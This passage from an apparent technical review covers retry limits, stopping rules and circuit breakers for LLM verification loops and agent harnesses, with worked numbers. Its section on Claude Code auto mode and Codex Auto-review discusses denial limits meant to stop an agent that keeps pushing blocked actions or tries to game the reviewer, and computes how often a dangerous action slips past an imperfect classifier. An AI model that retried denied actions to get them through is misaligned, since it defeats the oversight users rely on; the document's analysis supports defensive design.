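An uninformative verifier should leave *b* unchanged, and the system would then have stopped at once. It didn't because of how VRR-Stop estimates the verifier's error rates without labels. The method assumes that answers fall into two groups, one with many acceptances and one with few, and fits those groups to the vote counts. When *J* is near zero, the groups overlap almost completely, and many different fits look equally good. The actual false rejection rate was 61%, but the method estimated 27% with 120 samples and 7.7% with 300, so more data made the estimate worse.

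A right answer in this setting typically received three acceptances and five rejections. With the true error rates, those votes leave *b* at about 80%. With the estimated rates, five rejections look like overwhelming evidence of a mistake, and *b* falls below 0.2%. The system then sends the answer to a repairer that damages 94% of the right answers it receives. (The paper's appendix describes the error as inflating *b*, but by its own formula an underestimated false rejection rate lowers *b* after a run of rejections.)

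A large estimation error is harmless if it leaves the decision unchanged. For Mistral, the estimated false acceptance rate was 66 percentage points too low, yet VRR-Stop finished within 0.3 points of the same rule using the true rates. In simulations, estimation errors reversed the decision 18% of the time when *J* was at most 0.15 and the gain or loss at stake was at most 10 points, compared with 1.4% of the time when either was clearly larger.

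VRR-Guard avoids the estimates. The system keeps its best answer so far and replaces it only if a new version receives at least five more acceptances, out of eight, than the kept answer did. At the end it delivers the kept answer, even if later versions exist. In the billing problem, the first answer had four acceptances and the damaged one had six, so VRR-Guard would have kept the correct 75 dollars.

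The large margin makes the fallback very cautious. An answer with four or more acceptances can never be replaced, because a challenger would need at least nine votes and only eight are cast. VRR-Guard therefore comes close to never repairing, except when the verifier mostly rejects the first answer. For the Llama verifier, Wu and colleagues calculate that a wrong answer would replace a right one in about 0.6% of rounds, again assuming independent votes. This caution lowered accuracy in the unaltered GSM8K run, where VRR-Guard reached 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five compulsory repairs.

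Keeping old versions also makes it fairly safe to try a repair. The gain formula counts every damaged answer as a loss because the loop delivers its latest version. If the system keeps the earlier answer, a damaged answer is a loss only if the system later chooses it. Most of the risk is then in choosing between versions.

### Whether the odds stay constant

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) are far more optimistic about retrying in *The 4/δ Bound*. They model a system in which a language model works with a formal verifier, a program that proves mathematically that other software is free of certain errors. The work has four stages: the model writes code, the code has to compile, the model supplies invariants (statements that remain true each time a loop runs), and a solver checks the resulting logical conditions.

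Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the loop retries the same stage. One stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or about 13 attempts at δ = 0.3. For any δ above zero, the loop finishes with probability 1, and the chance of a very long run falls exponentially with its length. If real systems behaved this way, a developer could measure δ and set a time limit with confidence.

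The paper reports more than 90,000 simulated trials, all of which reached verification in about the predicted number of steps. For each trial, a program drew the number of attempts at each of the four stages from the probability distribution that the theorem assumes, then added up the draws. The trials' agreement with the theorem confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that a real model has a constant chance of success.

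Wu and colleagues measured that chance for repairs in their unaltered GSM8K run. A repair fixed 41.5% of wrong answers in the first round and 3.2% in the fifth. At the first rate, a fix takes 2.4 attempts on average, and at the second it takes 31. They suggest that repairs fix the easy errors first and leave the difficult ones.

Their final results also differ from what constant odds would predict. Based on the first-round values of α and β, 94% of answers in the unaltered run should have been right after five repairs, but 87.5% were. In the stress setting, accuracy should have settled near 29%, but it fell to 12% after three repairs. VRR-Stop uses first-round values throughout, so this weakness affects both approaches. Wu and colleagues describe the assumption of constant odds as a local approximation.

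Even if the odds on each task stay constant, the 4/δ estimate is too low when tasks differ in difficulty and δ is averaged across them. Suppose half the tasks have a δ of 0.5 and half have a δ of 0.1. The average δ is 0.3, which gives an estimate of 13 attempts. But the easy half takes 8 attempts on average and the hard half takes 40, so the overall average is 24. If even a few tasks have a δ of zero, because the check is broken or the model cannot do the work, there is no finite average.

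Dantas and colleagues recognise that performance can drift, so they recommend tracking the recent success rate and clearing the model's context or changing its sampling settings when the rate drops below 0.3. That advice is sensible, and it also makes the measured rate a better guide to stopping than the formula. If a loop was expected to take 13 attempts and has made no progress after 13, the estimate of δ was probably too high for this task.

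### How quickly the benefit runs out

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured how the benefit of resampling declines with additional attempts. They generated 50 programs for each task in several coding benchmarks, used visible tests to choose one, and graded it on hidden tests. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on MBPP+, going from one attempt to four gave 83% of the improvement gained by going from one to 50, and going from one to eight gave 93%.

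These figures also suggest that the tasks still unsolved after four attempts were harder than those already solved. If every remaining solvable task had the same chance of success on each attempt, a loop with 83% of the improvement after four attempts would have about 98% after eight, but the actual figure was 93%.

The 83% and 93% come from one model on one set of short exercises, so they do not justify a universal cap of four or eight. In the same paper, the number of attempts a 3-billion-parameter model needed to match a single attempt by a 14-billion-parameter model ranged from four on two of the benchmarks to eight on MBPP+ and sixteen on LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder programming problems.

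The time an attempt adds also varies. Galanti and colleagues generated attempts in parallel, which uses computing capacity that would otherwise be idle. On their Nvidia hardware, eight parallel attempts took only 1.73 times as long as one. A repair loop can't save time this way, because each repair has to wait for the previous verdict. A fourth repair may therefore be a poor use of the user's time even when a fourth parallel sample would add little time.

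Raising the retry cap would do little when a model keeps failing to produce a correct program, or when its tests often can't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks still had no correct program after 500 attempts. On BigCodeBench, another set of coding tasks, the problem was often the tests. When a compressed 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own, many correct and incorrect programs passed and failed exactly the same tests. Choosing among 50 programs with those tests gave 53.5% accuracy, compared with 67.9% using the benchmark's visible tests.

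### Repair or a fresh start

The gain formula also applies to resampling. If a fresh answer is right with probability *p* whether or not the old one was right, then α equals *p*, β equals 1 − *p*, and the boundary becomes *p*. The system should discard an answer only if it is less likely to be right than a new one.

A repaired answer is right with probability *b*(1 − β) + (1 − *b*)α. With α at 0.3, β at 0.1 and *b* at 0.2, that comes to 42%, so a fresh start is better only if *p*, the generator's chance of getting this particular task right, is above 42%. After several rejections the task is probably harder than average, so the generator's overall accuracy overstates *p*.

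In Wu and colleagues' stress setting, repair left 21% of right answers right and fixed 32% of wrong ones. A fresh draft that was right only a third of the time would have beaten repair whether the original answer was right or wrong. They also compared repair directly with independent resampling, cutting the first drafts short and altering the repairer's problem from the third round onwards. Accuracy under repair rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds as the model completed its unfinished drafts, then fell to 12% by the sixth. Accuracy under resampling stayed between 47% and 85% throughout.

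The collapse is weaker evidence for resampling than it seems, because the researchers had put the fault in the repairer's input. But the experiment does show why a bad repair loop keeps getting worse. Each repair starts from the previous version, so an error can carry over into every later one, whereas a fresh draft doesn't inherit it. Anchoring had a similar effect in Verma's coding experiment, where nobody had planted a fault. VRR-Stop coped only partly with the sudden change, finishing at 69.3%, while stopping after the second round would have given 86.7%.

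A system can also start again while keeping some of what it has learned. When BATS, a web-search agent by Liu and colleagues, continues with a lead or changes plan, its verifier replaces the full record of the attempt with a short summary of the main findings, the reasons for failure and suggestions for the next attempt. The agent can then use the facts it found without rereading a long, failed line of reasoning.

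The verification step as a whole seems to help. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, BATS with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 18.7% correctly when it stopped at the first answer that passed verification, compared with 15.4% without the verification module. The experiment did not test the summaries separately, so it does not show how much they contributed to the difference.

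BATS's accuracy rose further, from 18.7% to 24.6%, when it continued after an answer passed verification, spent the rest of its allowance on new attempts, and then had a model choose among the verified answers. This does not conflict with VRR-Stop, because BATS keeps its earlier answers and a failed new attempt cannot overwrite them. The extra attempts still cost money, and the final choice depends on another model's judgement.

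Raising the limit on tool uses did little by itself. A standard agent without BATS scored 10.3% when allowed 10 uses of each tool and 12.6% when allowed 100. With the higher limit, it still averaged only about 14 searches because it usually stopped on its own. When the researchers showed the agent its remaining uses after each step, it scored 12.8% with a limit of 10. For agents like this one, stopping too early can be as much of a problem as retrying too often.

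### When a model reviews its own work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, was an early warning about such reviews. Wu and colleagues cite it for the finding that models without a reliable outside signal can miss their own errors and corrupt right answers. Researchers have since trained models specifically to correct themselves, so "cannot" is now too strong. In the unaltered GSM8K run, a small model that judged and repaired its own answers improved from 74.0% to 87.5%.

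The warning about corrupted answers still holds for at least some 2026 models. Orzechowski and colleagues tested seven models on database questions, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several open models. They compared the automatic ontology check with a judge, the agent's own model, which reread the question, the query, its results and the answer. Each time either one flagged an answer, the agent was told why and got one retry. The counts in the table come from the study, while the percentages in brackets and the boundary are calculated here from its published rates.

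| Source of the flag | Flagged answers that were already right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers damaged | Boundary *b*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology check | 83% | 28 (28%) | 5 (1%) | 97% |
| The agent's own model | 69% | 40 (19%) | 83 (18%) | 51% |

The judge caught 40% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for the ontology check, and its flags were right nearly twice as often. But retrying the answers it flagged made the results worse, losing 83 right answers and gaining 40. Retrying on the ontology check's flags produced a small net improvement, even though about five in six of those flags were wrong.

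The stopping rule explains this reversal. After a flag from the ontology check, *b* was 83% and the boundary was 97%, so a retry was worthwhile. After a flag from the judge, *b* was 69% and the boundary was 51%, so a retry wasn't. The agents left nearly all right answers alone after a false alarm from the ontology check, but spoiled almost a fifth of them after one from the judge. The study doesn't establish why. A model's written objection may be more persuasive than a message about an undeclared database term, especially to the model that wrote it.

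More detailed feedback from the ontology check made no detectable difference to accuracy in the registered comparison. After the same flags, a plain request to re-check the answer fixed 20% of wrong answers and damaged 0.2% of right ones, while a specific message fixed 28% and damaged 1%.

Even when retrying helped overall, the ontology check triggered about 25 retries for each net correction. The median retry took 46 seconds and used about 66,000 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). On a different database, retrying after the same kind of check lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.8, by 3.8 points. A developer therefore needs to count how many answers retries fix and how many they damage on the actual task, since a verifier's ability to spot errors doesn't show how the agent will respond when an answer is flagged.

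### Retries that repeat an action

A retry can lead to a wrong answer and a larger bill, but an agent that sends messages or makes payments can also repeat an action. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees a failure, tries again and pays a second time. The stopping rule doesn't account for this because it depends only on whether the final answer is right.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes several ways an agent's view can differ from what happened. A request may time out after the other system has acted on it. A completed change may take a while to become visible. An operation may only partly finish, or another process may have changed the record in the meantime. Repeating the action immediately is risky in all these cases.

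The proposed remedy is to check whether the action succeeded before retrying it. When the response is ambiguous, the software waits, then reads the relevant record without changing anything. It reports success if the record shows that the action succeeded, and repeats the action if the record shows that it did not. If the evidence is inconclusive, it waits and checks again, up to a limit. The check has to cover the whole intended result because, for example, an invoice record may exist but lack its amount.

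Each action also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The key matters when a change is slow to appear, because the check may wrongly indicate that nothing happened. If the receiving system doesn't support these keys, a small risk of duplication remains.

The researchers compared this method with direct retries in 300 simulated runs. A small Google model had to set up a customer and send one welcome message, or record an invoice, while the simulation injected faults. They report that the method led to significantly fewer duplicate actions, with similar rates of task success. The two tasks were simple and the faults artificial, so the size of the effect in a live system is uncertain. But the techniques are long established in distributed computing, and the reason for using them does not depend on the model.

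Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. An exact repeat within the same time window gets the same key, but if a verification loop rejects an email after the agent has sent it, the generator's new version gets a different key. The receiving system would then treat the second email as a separate request. The developer can prevent this by assigning one key to the task before the first attempt and reusing it for every version, or by running all the checks and retries on a draft and sending only the final version.

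## How rejection limits are built

The stopping rule in the previous section requires estimates of how often retries fix or damage an answer, which most developers don't have. A fixed limit on a count, such as the number of rejections, is simpler, but the developer has to decide what to count and what resets the count to zero. If the reset is badly chosen, the count may never reach the limit.

### What to count

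In a loop that ends at the first acceptance, the number of consecutive rejections equals the total. The two differ when a task has many checked steps, because some steps pass and others fail. The table compares the common choices.

| What the breaker counts | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections in a row | A check that nothing can pass | A loop in which an occasional step passes |
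| Total rejections | Failures spread over a long task | Nothing in the end, but it also stops long tasks that are going well |
| Rejections among the most recent checks | A high rejection rate | A low rejection rate that never ends |
| Cost or time | Any endless loop, whatever the cause | The reason for the trouble |
| Rounds without change | Retries that repeat themselves | Retries that differ but are no better |

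Each count also needs a scope, such as one claim, one answer, one session or one turn (the work an agent does between receiving a message and handing back control). If the scope is too narrow, the count resets before it reaches the limit. If it is too wide, failures on one part of a task use up the allowance for the rest.

The right limit can depend on whether anyone is waiting. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes design decisions for harnesses, the programs that turn a language model's replies into actions. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, waits about ten minutes for a failing model provider to recover when a person is watching, and an hour or more when nobody is.

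The harness should enforce the limit, because a few lines of ordinary code can enforce a count exactly, while a limit written into the prompt works only if the model follows it. Joshi argues that a sentence in a prompt makes a habit less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Crewroom, telling the model not to repeat itself didn't make duplicate closing messages any less frequent, though this is one observation on one system.

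### A breaker with three limits

The pseudocode below checks the claims in an answer one at a time. It combines a limit of three consecutive rejections per claim, a limit of six rejections per task, and a test for lack of progress. The numbers are only examples.

```
total = 0                          # rejections in the whole task

for each claim in the answer:
    in_a_row = 0                   # rejections of this claim
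    last_reason = none

    while the claim is open:
        verdict, reason = verify(claim)

        if verdict is "accept":
            close the claim as verified
        else:
            in_a_row = in_a_row + 1
            total = total + 1

            if total is 6:
                end the task: "total limit"
            else if reason is last_reason:
                close the claim: "no progress", reason
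            else if in_a_row is 3:
                close the claim: "three in a row", reason
            else:
                last_reason = reason
                claim = retry(claim, reason)
```

On the bridge question, with the archive still offline, the breaker runs as follows.

| Check | Claim | Verdict | In a row | Total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened in 1931 | Accept | 0 | 0 | Close as verified |
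| 2 | Cost 4.2 million dollars | Reject: page offline | 1 | 1 | Retry |
| 3 | The same cost, reworded | Reject: page offline | 2 | 2 | Close: no progress |

The loop ends after one retry, with a record of which claim failed and why. Without the progress test, it would have retried once more before reaching three rejections in a row. In a longer report with ten costs from the same archive, each cost would use two rejections, and the breaker would reach its total limit and end the task at the third. That saves effort on the other seven, but also leaves any later claim unchecked, even one that another source could confirm.

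The system counts consecutive rejections separately for each claim, so it can still check the year if the page for the cost is unreachable. With a single count for the whole answer, the result would depend on which claim came first.

The progress test needs the same problem to get the same rejection reason each time. If a model writes the reasons freely, it may write "page offline" once and "source unavailable" the next time, and the test will miss the repetition. A fixed list of reason codes avoids this but can hide progress. If a program fails eight tests and then two, it has improved, but the code is "tests failed" both times, so the breaker should also compare the number of failures. Comparing the answers themselves catches exact copies but not the near-copies that Verma found in repair loops.

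### Resets in stop hooks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users add their own verifier as a stop hook, a check that runs whenever the model finishes responding. The hook can let the turn end, or block it from ending and give the model a reason to continue. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, stop hooks can extend a turn at most eight times in a row. Claude Code ignores the next block and lets the turn end. The count resets each time the model calls a tool.

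Suppose a hook requires all tests to pass, but one test needs a server that no longer exists. When the model tries to end its turn, the hook blocks it and the count rises to one. The model then edits a file or reruns the tests. Both are tool calls, so the count returns to zero. As this cycle repeats, the count never exceeds one. The cap takes effect only if the model responds to eight blocks in a row with text alone.

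The reference doesn't explain the reset. It may be meant to protect long tasks, where a hook can have good reason to send the model back more than eight times and a tool call suggests that the model is working on the problem. But a model can make tool calls without making progress. Joshi lists a similar fault, in which one way of continuing a turn skips the step counter, so the turn never reaches its step limit.

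Anthropic gives hook authors a way to prevent this. The hook receives a flag, `stop_hook_active`, which is true when the model is already continuing because of a stop hook. A hook that lets the turn end whenever the flag is true allows only one retry. A developer who wants three retries can have the hook count them in a file, ignoring tool calls. A setting can raise the cap of eight, but this doesn't affect a loop that never reaches the cap.

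The hook may also be faulty. In *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem*, Mensch describes how his company used hooks to stop Claude Code from skipping steps, then ran into retry storms when a hook had a bug. A limit inside the hook may fail along with the hook, so the harness still needs its own limit.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has instead removed its limit. Its stop hooks could at first block an ending only once in a row. In March 2026, *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* (Eternal, 2026) let them continue a turn indefinitely and added the same flag. OpenAI's *Hooks* lists a default timeout of 600 seconds per hook, but this limits a single run of the check, so a hook that finishes within a second could still block every ending. Unless OpenAI has since added a cap, the hook's author has to supply one.

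### Limits on denied actions

Claude Code and Codex also have verifiers that judge actions before they run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier model blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for, and the agent then looks for a safer route. Codex has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. These loops check actions rather than finished answers, but a denial works like any other rejection, and blocking a harmless action is a false rejection.

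Anthropic documents two limits for auto mode: three blocks in a row and twenty in total. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood in May 2026, gives limits of three denials in a row and ten within a moving window, which *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes as the 50 most recent reviews. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, so OpenAI's limits may have changed.

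| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Longer limit | 20 in total | 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Scope | Session | Turn |
| What clears the longer count | Reaching the limit of 20 | A new turn, or older denials leaving the window |
| At the limit | The user has to approve the action | The turn stops |

An agent that repeatedly has two actions denied and then one allowed never reaches three denials in a row. The moving window stops it after 14 reviews, and the total limit of twenty would stop it after 29. If only one action in six is denied, any 50 reviews contain eight or nine denials, which is too few to trigger the moving window, so the agent continues until it reaches the total limit after about 120 actions.

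The total limit can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 of the company's own tool calls. At that rate, an agent would reach twenty blocks from false alarms alone after about 5,000 actions. If false alarms were independent, the chance of blocking a given three consecutive harmless actions would be roughly one in 16 million.

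False alarms probably come in groups. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If a company server is missing from the classifier's settings, the classifier may block every action that involves that server, so three blocks in a row become likely. The remedy is to add the server to the settings, since changing the agent's behaviour won't help.

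Claude Code also doesn't count some failures of the checking process. If a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, Claude Code denies the action but doesn't add the denial to either count. This matches the earlier distinction between a contradiction and an answer the verifier could not check.

### Why these agents stop, and what happens next

Anthropic says it lets the agent continue after a single denial because ending a long session over every false alarm would make the product hard to use. Its limits are a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want, because it is either overeager or under the control of hostile text. OpenAI stops Codex after repeated denials so that it is less likely to try to game the reviewer. OpenAI reports that, in its own use, Codex found an acceptable solution after a denial more than half the time.

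A low limit also gives a dangerous action fewer chances to get through. The Claude Code classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went too far. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a classifier that detects one version of an action will often detect the next. Even so, the calculation shows why a limit on denials can't make up for a verifier that misses many dangerous actions.

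Auto mode's response to reaching the denial limit has changed since its launch in March 2026. Originally, the decision went to a person, or the run ended if nobody was available. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the decision still goes to a person when one is available, but an unattended run now continues without the blocked action. An unattended run therefore needs a separate limit on time or cost, because the denial limit no longer ends it.

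Handing the decision to a person doesn't guarantee a better check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The company was promoting its own product, and each tester saw one dangerous request among many routine ones. A request that appears only after three denials might get more attention, especially if it shows what the classifier flagged.

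### Counting passes as well as failures

A loop can also require more than one acceptance. In Huang and Yang's 2025 pipeline for mathematical olympiad problems, a proof has to pass repeated checks before the system accepts it, and repeated failures end the attempt. Requiring several passes suits a verifier whose verdict can change between runs, because a single pass may be luck.

A hypothetical verifier might accept 90% of correct proofs and 30% of incorrect ones. If its checks are independent, requiring three passes in a row lets through 73% of correct proofs and 2.7% of incorrect ones. A correct proof is then 27 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, up from 3 times with a single check. Correlated mistakes, like those of Iyengar's judges, would make the improvement much smaller.

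The stricter rule also creates more false rejections. In the example, 27% of correct proofs fail at least one of the three checks, and a repair loop would then revise them. A developer who raises the number of required passes should therefore also allow more failures, or rerun the checks before changing the proof.

A borderline proof can also alternate between passing and failing without reaching either limit if each pass resets the count of consecutive failures and each failure resets the count of consecutive passes. A proof that passes half its checks needs 14 checks on average to get three consecutive passes. A limit on the total number of checks ensures that the loop ends.

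### Retries inside retries

A developer may set a limit of five attempts without realising that other parts of the system also retry. The code that sends requests to the model may try again after a network error, and the harness may repeat the whole step if that code gives up, so the limits multiply together.

Joshi found that when a provider fails in Crewroom, the part that sends requests tries three times. The harness allows six rounds of this, with a wait between rounds, so one step can produce 3 × 6 = 18 requests. If a verification loop with five attempts ran on top, it could send 90 requests in the worst case. A model acting as verifier through the same layers could add another 90.

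Joshi proposes two rules, written as invariants, which are conditions that should hold in every run. They apply to a failure episode, which starts with the first failure and ends when an answer arrives:

- Stated numbers limit the total time and attempts in an episode, and the first limit reached ends it.
- No part of the system retries a failure that another part has already retried.

Crewroom passed its tests for the first rule but breaks the second. Its limit on waiting rounds and its overall deadline keep the total finite. But having two limits on the same loop misled the user about when it would stop. In a test with an overloaded provider, the episode ended after about 260 seconds while the screen showed the ten-minute deadline.

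One option is to have a single function make every retry decision. It takes the error type, the attempts and time already used, and whether anyone is watching, and returns one action. Another is to give all the layers a single allowance that every request reduces. The breaker should also record failed requests separately from rejections. A network error uses time and may cost money, but the verifier has not judged any answer.

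Joshi suggests testing the limit with a simulated provider that never answers and a clock the test can move forward. The test counts the requests and checks that the loop ends on time. It can catch requests multiplying across parts of the code, which someone reading only one part would miss. The paper rests mainly on one harness that Joshi built, so it is better evidence that these faults occur than of how common they are.

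### Different limits for different failures

A single limit treats a wrong fact and an offline page alike, although they call for different responses. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, set separate responses for each type of failure in a system that controls robots. Each type has a list of recovery actions to try in order:

- If the robot can't find its target, it looks again and then changes its viewpoint.
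- If it makes no progress, it plans a new local route and then switches to another skill.
- If an action is unsafe, it stops safely and hands over to a person.

Each recovery action has its own limit, and all of them count toward a total limit for the task. When the total is used up, the system has to escalate or stop. It can also refuse to repeat a failed action unless there is new evidence, which is a stricter form of the progress test in the pseudocode.

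The robot's small movement corrections don't count as recovery actions. On the way back from a warehouse inspection, its route planner rejected several paths because of possible collisions before finding another. By Wang and colleagues' definition, this used none of the recovery allowance. If every correction counted, a robot could reach its limit by walking through a cluttered room. Similarly, a coding agent that fixes a typing error before submitting a program hasn't had the program rejected.

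The robot completed the inspection, but the paper doesn't compare its recovery limits with a single overall limit. The case for separate limits therefore rests on the reasoning. For a verification loop, a developer could start with something like this:

| Reason for rejection | Response | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts the answer | Replace the wrong claim | 3 new versions |
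| The answer is incomplete | Add what is missing | 2 new versions |
| The verifier could not check the answer | Wait, then check the same answer again | 2 repeat checks |

With these limits, the assistant would leave the claim about the bridge's cost unchanged, try the archive twice more and then stop. What the user then receives is a separate decision.

### When many tasks trip at once

A breaker that monitors one task can't detect whether other tasks are failing for the same reason. If an archive goes offline or someone installs a faulty test, hundreds of loops may all run until they reach their limits. A service-wide breaker monitors the trip rate, the share of tasks that reach their limit.

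Suppose a service handles 200 tasks an hour and 2% normally trip, which makes four an hour. If tasks trip independently, twelve or more would trip by chance in fewer than one hour in a thousand. If an outage makes the check impossible to pass for 30% of tasks, about 63 tasks trip each hour. At three attempts each, the 60 affected tasks waste 180 attempts an hour.

When breaker trips rise suddenly across unrelated tasks, the cause is probably something the tasks share, and the verifier is the first thing to check. The cause could also be the generator, if the developer has just changed the model or its prompt, or a batch of unusually hard tasks. Grouping the trips by reason helps to separate these cases, because an outage produces many trips with the same reason. A stronger test, as with a single task, is to send the verifier a few answers already known to be correct.

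The three states of Fowler's software circuit breaker fit this situation well. When the trip rate passes its limit, the service-wide breaker opens. New tasks skip the faulty check, and the system handles their answers as unverified. After a wait, the breaker becomes half-open and sends the verifier one of the known correct answers. If the verifier accepts it, the breaker closes and normal checking resumes. A known answer is a better test than a live task because the verifier might reject a live answer for being wrong.

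A faulty verifier can also lower the trip rate. If it starts accepting everything, the breaker never trips, which looks like an improvement. The set of known answers should therefore include some wrong ones, so that the service can detect a verifier that wrongly accepts answers as well as one that wrongly rejects them.

### Choosing the numbers

There is little direct evidence for the limits in use. Anthropic and OpenAI both explain why they stop an agent after repeated denials, but neither reports comparing a limit of three with two or five. Their agreement on three may only reflect convention. Codex recovers from more than half of denials, which supports allowing at least one more try but doesn't show how often a third try succeeds after two failures. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a denial. The share of sessions there that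 tripped the breaker can't be higher than that, but it could be far lower.

The best experiments on attempt limits come from coding exercises. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best caps were five attempts or fewer when a wrong program carried a heavy penalty, and Galanti and colleagues found that most of the benefit of resampling came within the first four attempts. Both results are for programs checked by tests, so they are a weak guide to how many times an agent should be allowed to try a blocked action.

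A developer can learn more from the system's own logs, which should record the task, attempt number, verdict, reason, cost and time for every attempt. People then check a sample of the accepted answers to see how many are correct. The table shows invented results for 1,000 tasks.

| Attempt | Tasks still in the loop | Accepted | Accepted and right | Attempts per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
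| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 665 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 120 | 102 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 180 | 36 | 25 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 144 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 134 | 5 | 2 | 67 |

A fourth attempt, made 144 times, produces five right answers and five wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the fourth attempt has no net benefit and the limit should be three. If wrong answers do little harm and attempts use few resources, a fourth may still be worthwhile. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, even the third attempt is a net loss, because its 11 wrong answers outweigh its 25 right ones.

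The sample should also include answers that the verifier rejected. If people find that many tripped tasks had a correct first answer, changing the limit will achieve little, and the developer should fix the verifier. Separate tables for each reason are also useful, because an overall average can hide a group of tasks on which retries never work.

Logs from a loop that stops after three attempts contain no information about a fourth. To test a higher limit, the developer can let a small random share of tasks continue past the current one, provided that the extra attempts carry no risk beyond the time and compute they use. A lower limit is easier to test, since the developer can check old logs to see which accepted answers it would have cut off.

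## What to deliver when the limit is reached

When a circuit breaker trips, the system still has at least one rejected answer, the reasons for rejection, and perhaps some parts that passed. It can end the task in one or more of the following ways.

| Outcome | What the user receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Nothing, or a bare refusal | The user may lose a correct answer |
| Report failure | The reason, and what the system tried | The user has to get the answer elsewhere |
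| Deliver the verified part | Only the claims that passed | The gaps may mislead |
| Deliver the best candidate with a caveat | The whole answer, and what the system did not verify | The answer may be wrong |
| Escalate | A decision from a person or a more capable checker | Delay, and the checker's time |

In the bridge example, the assistant could deliver the opening year as verified, give the cost with a caveat, and ask the city's archivist to confirm that figure. If the loop produced several versions, the latest isn't always the best, because repairs may have made it worse. A draft whose source is unreachable is usually better than one the evidence contradicts.

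### The reject option

In 1970, Chow studied a simpler version of this choice and worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, should decline to answer instead of guessing. Researchers call declining to answer the reject option, which is different from a verifier rejecting an answer.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes the decision to answer or decline in terms of three penalties. The penalty for declining has to be larger than the one for a right answer and smaller than the one for a wrong answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two categories. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and *c* for declining, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so chances of 88%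 and 96% lead to the same decision.

For a verification loop, it is easier to work with values. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 4 and withholding scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, delivering it without a caveat is worth

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

This is positive when *p* is above 80%, the same threshold as before. Compared with a right answer, withholding loses 1 and a wrong answer loses 5.

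### Adding a caveat to the choice

Chow's rule has no middle option. Suppose a caveat cuts the value of a right answer to 0.8, because the reader spends time checking it or hesitates to use it. The caveat also leaves only 30% of the harm of a wrong answer, or 1.2. Delivering with a caveat is then worth

0.8*p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.2

This is positive above 60%. The plain answer becomes the better choice when 5*p* − 4 exceeds 2*p* − 1.2, which happens above 93%.

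| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Answer with caveat | Withhold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.50 | −0.20 | 0 | Withhold |
| 70% | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | Caveat |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | Caveat |
| 97% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0 | Plain answer |

For other costs, let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer, *v* the share of a right answer's value that survives the caveat, and *h* the share of a wrong answer's harm that remains. The lower and upper thresholds are

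*hL* / (*v* + *hL*) and (1 − *h*)*L* / ((1 − *v*) + (1 − *h*)*L*)

The first threshold is below the second only if *h* is smaller than *v*. A caveat is therefore useful only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the value, however harmful a mistake is. If the caveat left 65% of the harm instead of 30%, its band would shrink to between 76% and 88%. If readers ignored it, all the harm would remain and the band would disappear, leaving Chow's original choice at 80%.

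Higher stakes raise both thresholds. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 50, a caveated answer needs about a 95% chance of being right, and a plain one needs 99.4%. The system will rarely be that confident in a claim that has just tripped the breaker.

Withholding an answer may also harm the user. If a stalled task is worth −0.5 to the user, the lower threshold in the original example falls from 60% to 35%, because even a doubtful answer may be better than none. The upper threshold stays at 93% because it depends only on the two ways of delivering an answer.

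The same model also gives a value for escalation. With a perfect checker, every right answer would score 1 and every wrong one 0, so the expected score would be *p*, the chance that the answer is right, before subtracting the resources the check uses. When that chance is 60%, the expected score without the checker is 0, so the checker adds 0.6. At 95%, a plain answer has an expected score of 0.75, so the checker adds only 0.2. A real checker makes mistakes and would add less. People's time is therefore best spent on the doubtful cases near the lower threshold.

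### Estimating the chance after a trip

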